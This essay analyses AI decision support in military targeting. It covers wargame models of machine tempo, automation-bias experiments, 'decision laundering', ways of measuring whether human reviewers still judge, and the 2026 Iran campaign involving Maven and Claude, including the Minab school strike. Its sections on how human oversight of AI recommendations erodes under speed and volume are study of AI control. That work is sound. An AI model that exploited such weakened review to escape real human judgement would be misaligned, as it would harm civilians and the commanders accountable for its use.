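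None of these wargames varied machine latency alone, and no published wargame that did so appears to be widely known. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) ran a tabletop battle in which some vehicles were autonomous and others had AI for situational awareness. They wanted to know how well the vehicles would fight and did not study escalation.

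A direct test would put human leaders in charge of the same automated forces in every game. The forces would react after one second, one minute or one hour, depending on the game. In half of the games at each speed, the leaders would review events at fixed times, and in the other half they would do so after a fixed number of machine moves. If faster machines led to more escalation only when reviews came at fixed times, the problem would be the number of moves that leaders miss between reviews. If faster machines led to more escalation with both kinds of review, speed would have some further effect, perhaps by frightening the leaders.

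### Moves between two reviews

Even rare unintended moves could become likely between human reviews. Suppose opposing machines make one move every 10 seconds and people review events every 30 minutes. The machines then make 180 moves between reviews. If each move has a 0.5 per cent chance of being a step that neither government intended, such as a drone crossing a border, the chance of at least one such step before the next review is 1 − 0.995¹⁸⁰, or about 59 per cent.

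| Time between moves | Chance with a review every 30 minutes | Chance with a review every 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | More than 99.9% | 78% |
| 10 seconds | 59% | 14% |
| 1 minute | 14% | 2.5% |

Here the risk depends only on the number of moves between reviews, so making the machines six times slower reduces it as much as reviewing them six times as often. Ten seconds between moves is fast for a language-model agent, which may need 40 seconds to write a single plan, so agents that write full plans would be nearer the bottom row of the table. Older automated defences could be in the top row.

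The 0.5 per cent is an invented figure, and the calculation applies it to every move at any speed. A slower machine might use the extra time to check its work, which would make slowing it down more valuable than the table indicates.

The calculation also treats mistakes as independent, but one software fault may cause many of them. At 0.5 per cent, the machines make an average of 0.9 unintended steps in half an hour. If these always came in bursts of nine, a burst would occur in only about one half-hour in ten, but people would then find nine incidents when they looked. The chance that anything goes wrong may therefore be lower than 59 per cent, but the harm when something does could be worse than that figure suggests.

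An unintended step leads to escalation only if the other side notices it, takes it for a deliberate act and responds with more force. Most stray drones, for example, don't lead to war. But if the other side's machines respond automatically, the step and the response could both occur well before the next review.

In this calculation, the risk of an accident grows with the number of moves, however quickly the machines make them. Most of Payne's games had an accident despite lasting far fewer than 180 moves, because he gave each nuclear action a much higher chance of going wrong. Speed matters because the machines can make more moves before anyone reviews them. Armed forces could therefore limit the number of moves between reviews as well as the time. If the machines had to stop for a review after every 20 moves, the chance of an unintended step before a review would fall from 59 per cent to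 about 10 per cent. However, they would have to pause every 200 seconds, which a force under attack might refuse to accept.

### Time left for the commander

A second calculation gives the time a commander has left to judge the options. It is *W* − *S* − *C*, where *W* is the crisis window (the time until the commander has to act), *S* is the time the staff needs to prepare options, and *C* is the time needed to check them.

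In the table's example, agents cut the staff's work from 40 minutes to 5, but checking takes 5 minutes longer because officers have to look for the software's mistakes.

| | Crisis window | Staff time | Checking time | Left to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has agents | 60 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Only our side has them | 60 | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Both sides have them | 30 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Both have them and the rival is faster still | 20 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

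If only one side has agents, its commander gets four times as long to think. Supporters of combining fast staff work with human decisions hope for this result. If the rival's agents cut the window to 30 minutes, the commander is back to ten minutes, and if they cut it to 20, the commander has no time left. In this example, agents save a net 30 minutes, so they give the commander more time only if the window shrinks by less than that.

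How much the window would shrink depends on what slows the rival down. A faster staff hardly changes the window if the rival's ships need two days to get into position. But if its missiles are already in range and its staff needs half an hour to choose targets, agents could remove most of that half-hour. Laird's argument implies that fear alone could also shrink the window, even if the rival's agents are slower than its opponents think. Horowitz argues that better sensors can lengthen it.

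The formula assumes that the staff, the checkers and the commander work one after another. A commander who starts thinking while the staff is still drafting has more time than the table shows. The formula also treats every minute as equally useful, although ten minutes with a good summary may be more useful than forty with sixty pages of options. And it does not show that a commander with more time will choose restraint. The Cuban Missile Crisis suggests that extra time can help, but the bargaining studies suggest that pressure sometimes helps people to settle.

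Each side's agents also reduce the other side's time to decide. A government that gains half an hour for its own commander may leave its rival with ten minutes and a strong reason to fire first. Moving missiles out of range could give both sides more time, and faster planning software alone could not undo that.

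## Whether human judgement still works at machine tempo

Meaningful human judgement depends on time, information, skill and authority. A higher tempo can reduce all four, so a commander who still has ten minutes to judge the options may not be judging them. Suppose an officer has to approve a strike on a lorry while forty other proposals wait in the queue. Opening the drone footage takes longer than reading the agent's summary, so the officer reads the summary and knows only what the agent included. An officer who hasn't planned a strike without the agent for a year may no longer notice that the summary omits a school across the road. The officer can refuse, but refusing holds up the queue and, unlike approving, has to be explained to a superior.

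Normally, one of these conditions can make up for a shortage of another, since an experienced officer needs less time and an officer with plenty of time can review the footage. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini warn, however, that time pressure, limited human attention and opaque software tend to occur together, leaving the person who formally decides with little real influence.

### Forty-five seconds per target

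The best-known figure for the pace of human approval is 80 targets an hour for one officer, or 45 seconds each. An opinion article in Pakistan Observer applies it to American strikes in the 2026 war against Iran but gives no first-hand source. The figure comes from a February 2024 Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson. The article opens with a 2020 exercise in North Carolina, in which a program picked out an old tank on satellite images, soldiers confirmed the choice, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. This opening appears in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). Later, a senior targeting officer estimates that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, and 30 without it.

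The 45-second figure is one officer's estimate of what he could do, made two years before the war. It also predates the addition of Anthropic's language model Claude to Maven, which began in late 2024. It therefore does not measure how Americans approved strikes on Iran.

The comparison with 30 targets an hour is still useful because the officer expected to spend 45 seconds on a decision that used to take him two minutes. Whether 45 seconds is enough depends on who has already examined the target. If analysts have worked on it for a day, a short final check may be reasonable. If the officer is the first person to see it, he barely has time to check the date of the picture and the list of protected sites, let alone question the estimate of civilian harm.

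Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes a report by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, on the Army corps that tested Maven. The corps aimed to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. In a demonstration, 20 soldiers handled the same workload as the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people. Each person who handled a target in the old cell had a chance to notice a mistake, even though much of the work was slow copying and matching that was not worth keeping.

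Israel's Lavender system, the usual comparison, is a database that used machine learning to list tens of thousands of men in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It is not a language model and does not write plans. In April 2024, +972 Magazine quoted an Israeli officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each target.

| Pace | Time per target | Words a person could read in that time |
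|---|---|---|
| 30 an hour (the American officer without Maven) | 2 minutes | 480 |
| 80 an hour (the same officer with Maven) | 45 seconds | 180 |
| 180 an hour (the pace reported for Lavender) | 20 seconds | 80 |
| 1,000 an hour (the Army's goal, with one commander deciding) | 3.6 seconds | 14 |

The 20-second figure is disputed. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin conclude in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the early accounts of decisions in seconds were probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, people did exercise judgement, but about the list as a whole. A commander who accepts a list that is 90 per cent accurate accepts about 100 wrong names in every 1,000, and only a review of each name could find them.

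Language models add to the volume of targets. In an interview with GZERO Media (2026), Manson says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards, and she warns that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Processing a target does not mean approving a strike on it, but if officers reviewed all 5,000 for 15 minutes each, they would need 1,250 hours a day, or 157 people working eight-hour shifts. At 45 seconds each, eight people would be enough. An armed force can have both the higher output and the smaller staff only by shortening the review.

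### A flawed first plan at the Army War College

Judgement can also fail when people have half an hour. The clearest account of this involving a language model comes from the Army War College's game of 18 July 2025, in which staff officers on a course planned operations for the Army's Pacific command. Earlier experiments had made the organisers wary of Donovan, a tool based on GPT-4o, but as soon as they allowed one team to use it, the team asked it for a plan.

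Donovan's plan looked sound but required more resources than the team had. According to Wilcox and Metcalf, it anchored the players, who kept thinking within the first proposal they had seen. They needed thirty minutes of play to notice the shortfall. Even then, one member deferred to the tool and told the others, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the delay in changing the plan nearly made the team lose the game.

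The team failed in two different ways. Anchoring kept it from looking for a better plan while everyone still believed in the first one. Later, a player showed automation bias by trusting the tool's output over evidence that was already available. A longer review might prevent the first failure, since the team did find the flaw after playing for a while. It would help less with the second, because that player already had the evidence.

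Seventeen days earlier, at another exercise, Army strategists in training had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. They did not simply accept the advice of Donovan, the AI system they were using, and their final proposal was far less aggressive than its first recommendation. But they never considered Taiwan, which was also missing from Donovan's answers. The instructor noticed the omission and said students had been leaving Taiwan out since it faded from the news.

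The exercise suggests that a person and a tool can overlook the same thing. Wilcox and Metcalf go further and conclude that such models cannot raise a consideration that nobody has given them, whatever the prompt. One exercise can't establish that, because nobody appears to have asked Donovan what the proposal had overlooked, and a newer model might have mentioned Taiwan unprompted. An experienced outsider caught the omission, and a fast headquarters with a small staff has fewer such people.

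Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from both events "anecdotal and experiential". They do not report how often teams without a tool become attached to a bad first plan, and a confident colonel's flawed proposal might have anchored the team just as firmly.

### Nine countries and 236 cadets

Controlled experiments on automation bias have used simpler tasks. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Half of the advice was wrong.

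People who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Some knowledge of AI seems to create more trust in it than either none or a lot. A two-hour introduction to a new planning agent could therefore make officers at a headquarters more willing to follow it before they understand its weaknesses.

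Changing an answer is not always a mistake, though. On average, participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than a coin toss, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer. They also changed their answers to match the AI about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds. This fits earlier research cited by Horowitz and Kahn, in which time limits increased automation bias. But a round's difficulty depended on both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of time pressure.

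In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the right answer, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all rounds and the civilians in 9.0 per cent, including rounds where the advice was right. For only the easier rounds with wrong advice, the estimates are about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians, adjusted for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

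The cadets were also more likely to change their answer when they heard that the adviser had extensive testing and training (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when they heard it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). Kahn and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in a real headquarters if the label were accurate. In the experiment, the adviser described as well tested was wrong just as often as the other, so the label increased the cadets' trust even though the advice was no better.

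Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. That count looks doubtful, so it may not show that excessive distrust is the bigger problem. They say that they included only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. The design should have given the cadets about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, and the AI should have contradicted them in roughly half of those, but the published total is 516. The researchers therefore seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept the answer after the AI agreed would count as having rejected good advice. The figures on wrong advice are less affected, because a cadet could switch to a wrong answer only after starting with the right one.

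The result for wrong advice is encouraging, but it comes from students who answered a survey for a little course credit. It also does not show that training caused it, since people who choose West Point may differ from other students in many ways. Neither experiment used a language model. The advice was a single word, friendly or hostile, which people could compare with a picture. An agent that proposes a strike also writes a paragraph explaining why. Reading the explanation might help an officer notice a weak argument, or it might persuade an officer who would have questioned the recommendation alone.

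### When the tool is usually right

A tool with a good record is harder to supervise. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varies. People who find a mistake every few minutes keep looking for more, but after a week without finding any, they start to assume there are none.

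Suppose an officer checks 80 targets an hour from a tool that is wrong about 20 of them. The officer knows this and catches 90 per cent of the mistakes, so two wrong targets get through. A better version is wrong about only four, but the officer has come to trust it and catches half. Two wrong targets still get through, so the people on the ground are no safer even though the tool makes a fifth as many mistakes.

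The errors that remain are also likely to be harder to see. An officer can spot a plan that sends a jet without fuel. It takes more expertise to notice that the chosen sensor can't see through that evening's cloud, a kind of fault found in the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment. Human analysts could correct Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets, because they were better at the task. In tests reported in 2024, they identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. Once software overtakes its reviewers, they have to find the few mistakes of a system that usually does better than they would.

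The reviewers' own judgement may also be getting worse. Wilcox and Metcalf fear that officers who routinely let a machine think for them will lose judgement that takes a career to build. An officer learns how a fuel shortage affects a plan partly by writing a plan that runs out of fuel and having a supply officer point it out. An agent that writes the first draft takes away this practice. The loss may not show for years, because today's colonels learned their trade without agents, while the lieutenants who start with agents will be reviewing them in 2045.

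More options don't necessarily help. Ten courses of action give a commander a wider choice than three, but comparing them takes time the commander might have used to ask whether to attack at all. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems* raises the concern that the pace and number of recommendations make it hard for anyone to verify them independently.

Overreliance on automation has already contributed to deaths in war. Horowitz and Kahn point to two accidents in 2003 in which faults in the Patriot air-defence system's automatic tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. The system made the first error, but the crews were poorly placed to stop it because organisational practice favoured the automatic settings. The accidents show how people can nominally supervise a machine with little ability to correct it, though Patriot crews had far less time than a military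 staff has to review a plan.

### Decision laundering

If an officer approves a strike without judging it, the record will still show a human decision. The term "decision laundering" describes this use of a human signature to hide that a machine made the choice.

If the lorry turned out to have carried flour, investigators would find that an agent had ranked the strike first of ten options and that a major had approved it after 40 seconds. The major would explain that the software had been right all month. The company would say that its product only makes recommendations, and the general would say that a qualified officer had approved the strike. All three statements would be true, even though nobody had weighed the lorry's cargo against the lives around it.

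Annett and Giordano write in *Losing the Loop* that human judgement remains "active, visible, and attributable" as long as AI only analyses and recommends. The major's approval is visible and investigators can attribute it to him, but his judgement was barely active. Rosen and Anderson-Samways criticise the same assumption in American policy. They argue that decision-support tools have received little scrutiny because officials presume that human judgement stays intact when software shapes a decision but does not carry it out.

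Commanders have always signed plans they could not check in full, relying on the work of dozens of officers, and few people would call that evading responsibility. A supply officer who calculated the fuel made a judgement and can explain it under questioning. But if an agent did the calculation, another agent checked it and the officer passed it on, there may be nobody to ask. Accountability is a much weaker reason for keeping people in charge if the responsible person had no realistic chance of deciding otherwise.

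Orders can lead an officer to rely too much on a system, just as the officer's own bias can. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote them. Retraining the officers who follow those procedures would not fix the problem.

Fear of blame can also push officers towards approval. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues finds that people usually condemn harmful action more than harmful inaction, even when the results are equally bad. That should make an officer reluctant to strike, but a recommendation that stresses urgency could reverse the incentive. In Wilcox and Metcalf's fictional Baltic scene, the software warns that each minute of delay raises the risk to NATO forces by 42 per cent. An officer who waits and loses soldiers will have ignored a written warning, whereas one who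 approves a mistaken strike will have followed the same advice as everyone else. This is an argument about incentives rather than a finding, but an armed force could test it by checking whom it disciplines after each kind of mistake.

### Poor judgement without machines

These failures matter for delegation only if people judge better without the agent, and people often judge badly. A staff on its third night of planning will also approve a trusted colleague's draft without checking it properly. Kahn and colleagues found that the cadets deferred to machines and people at similar rates, changing their answers in 6.5 per cent of rounds with an AI adviser and 6.1 per cent with a human one. In DASH-3, people's own plans were worse than the machine's, and evaluators found fewer than half of the human plans viable.

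A reviewer who rejects more of a machine's proposals is not necessarily a better one, because overruling a machine can also be fatal. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgement instead.

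Software can also give people more time to think. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that "in a perfect world" software would take over the technical details, so people could spend more of their time on strategy and on compliance with the law of war. An officer who no longer has to copy coordinates between three systems gains several minutes. The officer might use them to consider a school across the road from the target or move on to the next target, depending on how many targets headquarters expects the officer to approve.

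Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* proposes that operators stop checking each target and instead watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a change in the pattern of attacks. It argues that this is more realistic than asking someone under fire to review individual choices. The proposal suits defence against a drone swarm, where the system makes hundreds of similar decisions and a wasted shot does little harm. It suits air strikes much less. If a system's error rate rises from 2 to 10 per cent, the number of wrong strikes in a batch of 50 rises from about one to about five. An operator who waits for a pattern will find it only after several wrong strikes, and only if someone has checked what the bombs hit.

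Training and interface design are more promising ways to improve individual decisions. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and accepted less bad advice, which is consistent with education helping. The research that Kahn and colleagues summarise supports interfaces that make people examine the evidence and verify it themselves. For example, a targeting screen could have the officer mark the launcher on the image before showing what the agent found.

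Adding an explanation to each recommendation is a more popular but probably weaker remedy. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA promised systems that would explain their reasoning and convey their strengths and weaknesses. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* expresses scepticism about such technical fixes and says armed forces embrace an idealised picture of what the software can do. Kahn and colleagues cite evidence that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. When an officer has 45 seconds per target, reading an explanation also leaves less time to examine the original evidence.

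### Measuring whether reviewers still judge

An armed force could find out whether its officers are exercising judgement when they review proposals. The figure it is most likely to have already is the share of proposals that officers reject, but that isn't enough to show whether they are. Suppose two officers each review 100 plans, 10 of which contain a serious fault.

| | Faulty plans rejected | Sound plans rejected | Overall rejection rate |
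|---|---|---|---|
| Officer who reads the plans | 9 of 10 | 1 of 90 | 10% |
| Officer who rejects every tenth plan unread | 1 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 10% |

The two officers reject the same share of plans overall, but only the first distinguishes faulty plans from sound ones. The first rejects 90 per cent of faulty plans and about 1 per cent of sound ones, while the second rejects 10 per cent of each. The difference between these two rates is the useful measure of a reviewer. To calculate it, the force has to know which plans are faulty, and it can be sure of that only for faults it has planted itself. A reviewer who rejects faulty and sound plans at the same rate gives no more protection than rejecting plans at random.

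Small tests can mislead, because an officer who catches 18 of 20 planted faults might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. The planted faults also need to resemble those the agent makes, because officers who catch every plan with an impossible flight time might still miss every plan based on a day-old photograph.

To measure the effect of tempo, researchers could ask officers to approve or reject similar plans, with 15 minutes, two minutes, 45 seconds or 20 seconds for each, in random order. The measure would be the gap between how often officers approve sound plans and how often they approve flawed ones. If the gap hardly shrank between 15 minutes and two, the worry about faster approval would be exaggerated, at least for plans of that kind. If it vanished at 45 seconds, a rule requiring human approval at that pace would do little good. Some officers should receive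 advice from a language model with a written argument, some the same advice from a named colleague, and some no advice. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the problem is advice from a machine or lack of time.

Ordinary software logs could provide an easier way to check whether an officer is exercising judgement. They can record how long each proposal stays open and whether the officer looked at the original images. An officer who is weighing each proposal should take longer over a target next to a hospital than over a radar in the desert. If approvals take 40 seconds in both cases, the officer is probably just trying to keep up with the queue.

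To learn whether an officer has real authority to refuse a proposal, investigators would have to track what happens after refusals, because logs cannot show this. If most rejected proposals are sent to another officer for approval an hour later, or if officers who refuse often lose their posts, that authority is only formal, however much time officers have for review.

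## What the 2026 campaign against Iran adds to the wargames

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and American staffs used software containing a language model to help choose targets. The campaign involved records that were ten years out of date and an enemy who was still fighting nine months later, and officers in a wargame rarely have to cope with either. The Pentagon has published little about how its staffs used the software, so many of the details come from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

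### What Maven does and what Claude did in it

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage, according to a Newsmax explainer. It has since grown into the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, which supports most of the steps between detection and strike. The system combines more than 150 data inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Image-recognition software picks out possible targets in satellite pictures. Maven then compares the available aircraft and missiles and gives the commander attack options. In the lorry example, one program could show the drone's picture, the lorry's position and the jet that could get there soonest.

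Anthropic's language model Claude lets officers question Maven in ordinary language. Officials have said little about what else Claude did in the war. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), said in a video that "a variety of advanced AI tools" helped his staff sift vast amounts of data in seconds. He named no product in the remarks quoted in The Week's *Does the Iran war mark the beginning of a new era*. He also said people kept the final say over what to attack and when. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on Maven's performance.

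Press accounts go further. The Washington Post reported in March that Maven was generating and prioritizing targets, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. A former naval intelligence officer writes in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) that Claude helps planners sort information and decide on targets and priorities. He cites newspaper reports for Claude's use in Iran, so his article does not independently confirm it. None of these accounts reports which targets Claude recommended or how often officers changed its order of priority.

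He classifies Claude as decision support because people make the final decision, though its ranking of targets may still determine which ones a busy commander looks at.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about where delegation should stop. The company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully automated strikes. President Trump told federal agencies and military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic (Angelo, 2026, *Trump's strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*), but Claude was still part of Maven when the war began. Newsmax reported during the war that the arrangement was ending and that Google, OpenAI and xAI were possible replacements.

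Anthropic's condition would have ruled out strikes made without any human decision, but an officer could still have approved Claude's ranking after a few seconds per target. A customer can also avoid a limit in one supplier's terms by switching to another supplier, unless the new one insists on the same limit or the government makes it a rule.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS estimate quoted by Newsmax. The Washington Institute puts the total at more than 13,000 after 38 days. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), a Newsweek analysis, gives the same figure for the first month. The average was therefore about 340 a day by the first account, or 430 by the second.

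A military can carry out a strike every 86 seconds even if choosing each target takes much longer, because it can work on many targets at once. In the same way, a car factory can finish a car every minute although each one takes a day to build. For any steady process, the number of items in progress equals the rate of output multiplied by the time each item takes, a rule known as Little's law. The table shows what this rule gives for a campaign of 400 strikes a day.

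| Time to prepare one target | Targets in preparation at any moment |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | About 4 |
| 1 day | 400 |
| 10 days | 4,000 |

All three staffs would strike 400 targets a day. An observer could tell the staffs apart only by following individual targets from the first report to the strike, or by knowing how many targets were in preparation.

The first day is even weaker evidence about speed because planners had drawn up a target list beforehand. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that staff fed potential targets into Maven before 28 February, and that the software helped produce recommended "Day 1" targets. AlterNet's *How Trump's 'delusional faith in himself' drove his foreign policy blunder*, which summarises an article in The Atlantic, credits the success of the first few days to decades of American study of a war with Iran.

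No public source appears to give the number of first-day targets that staff had prepared in advance. If 900 of 1,000 were ready, officers had to find and approve a new target about every 14 minutes. If only 500 were ready, they had about three minutes for each new one. A naval base can stay on a target list for years, but the strike that hit Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei that day would have needed recent information about where he was.

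The officials said staffs in earlier wars took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and check how each fitted the aims of the operation. Before the attack on Iran, they said, staffs did much of that work in several minutes with Maven. Cooper made a larger claim, that AI had cut processes lasting hours or days to seconds, but the published accounts do not say which processes he meant. Like the figures from the Air Force's DASH experiments, these cover only parts of the cycle.

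Listing targets faster may also have stopped mattering fairly early in the war. Manson's figure of 5,000 targets a day for Maven is at least ten times the number that American forces were striking after three weeks. If she is right, something other than the software limited the pace of strikes, such as the supply of aircraft and missiles, the time for human review or a shortage of targets worth hitting. O'Connor cites Axios's sources as saying that by July, Cooper was telling the White House that the target list had been "mostly exhausted".

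### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The Los Angeles Times calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children.

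The school building had once stood inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall was built between the school and the compound sometime from 2013 to 2016 (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). By 2018 the images also showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the school as a military site.

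CENTCOM opened a full investigation in March and received the findings in April, but by late November the Pentagon had not released them. The public therefore knows the findings only through increasingly detailed leaks. In March, sources told CNN that CENTCOM had worked out the target's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency information, according to a report carried by the broadcaster KEYT. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

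Officials involved in the investigation gave the fullest account in September, in a Bloomberg report that ran in the Los Angeles Times. Besides the outdated record, they blamed the administration's demand for an overwhelming attack, which left less time to finalise targets. They also pointed to staff cuts. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that work to prevent civilian harm, and CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

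Finally, they said that some CENTCOM personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven. These personnel expected the software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and the investigators did not know why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The expectation was therefore technically reasonable, but the software did not yet have this function on 28 February.

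This differs from ordinary automation bias because some staff apparently trusted a check that did not exist. Suppose ten of 1,000 targets are out of date, and three reviewers, working independently, each have a 50% chance of noticing each outdated target. On average, 1.25 of the ten go unnoticed. If staff cuts remove one reviewer and another relies on software that doesn't check for outdated targets, an average of five go unnoticed. These invented figures show how two changes that each look modest can together quadruple the number of mistakes.

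No published account establishes that AI chose the school on its own, as The New Indian Express points out. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but he did not claim to have seen the findings. It is also unclear whether Claude helped recommend the site, because the officials spoke of Maven as a whole.

Haste is better supported as a cause, though it was only one of several. The record had been wrong for years, so a slower campaign could also have hit the school unless someone had used the extra time to check a recent image. According to KEYT, an official told CNN that the failures "went back years" and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

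The UN mission concluded that the United States had not taken every feasible step to confirm that the building was a military target, a failure that in its view "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike and another that day, which killed 22 people in Lamerd, were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. These judgements concern what the United States owed civilians, whatever tools it used, and do not establish how much of the blame belongs to software and how much to haste.

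### Maven's early years in Somalia

One school can't show whether AI-assisted targeting usually harms more or fewer civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study by the monitoring group Airwars, looked for an answer in earlier American strikes in Somalia, where special forces received Maven in December 2017, according to Manson's reporting. At that time Maven was a system for detecting people and vehicles in drone footage. It had no language model, so the study covers a much narrower tool than the one used in Iran.

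Shabibi compared alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven arrived with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures from the version of the study that The Intercept published.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
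| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 54 additional deaths. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance, since a difference this large would appear roughly one time in four even if the true share had stayed the same.

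A change in the rules also complicates the comparison. Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the conditions for a strike and could alone have produced both more strikes and riskier ones. Airwars also doesn't know which strikes used Maven, because the Pentagon rarely discloses it. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, acknowledges that other factors contributed and concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven caused the extra deaths.

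A case in Syria better illustrates how such a tool can contribute to a mistake. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. According to a survivor, the vehicle was carrying three farm workers home. He lost an arm, and both of his friends died. The US military rejected his claim that they were civilians. If he is right, the software found a real vehicle and people misjudged who was in it, a judgment they would not have had to make during the raid without the detection.

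### Fast strikes and an unfinished war

Cooper says the United States achieved its military objectives in under 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region and American interests. Faster intelligence also made flying safer for American crews. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely did what their makers programmed them to do. The Georgia Tech article adds that this performance depended on decades of investment and on skilled staff, so another armed force could not simply buy the same results.

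In May, *The Unintended Consequences of Iran's Asymmetric Strategy and America's AI War* (Feldstein, 2026) described the war as unique in the scale of both its AI use and its asymmetric fighting, in which a weaker side avoids the stronger side's strengths. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor in November that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In his view, targeting software produces as many valuable targets as possible, but nobody has built it to predict whether hitting them will win the war.

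Events since the spring support Feldstein's view. According to O'Connor, Iran is still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that use the Strait of Hormuz, which it has effectively blockaded. Cooper's claim about Iran's ability to threaten its neighbours therefore looks premature at best. Arquilla (2026) judges in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic air power failed again, even with the help of AI.

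That "yet again" also limits what the war can show about speed. As O'Connor notes, the United States had overwhelming firepower in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan and did not get the result it wanted there either. Slower targeting might have produced the same stalemate in Iran with fewer bombs dropped, so the war gives little reason to think that fast targeting caused the strategic failure. But the United States had far better software than Iran, used it from the first hour, and still failed strategically. That contradicts the boldest claim for agents, that the side that adopts them first will gain a decisive advantage at every level of war.

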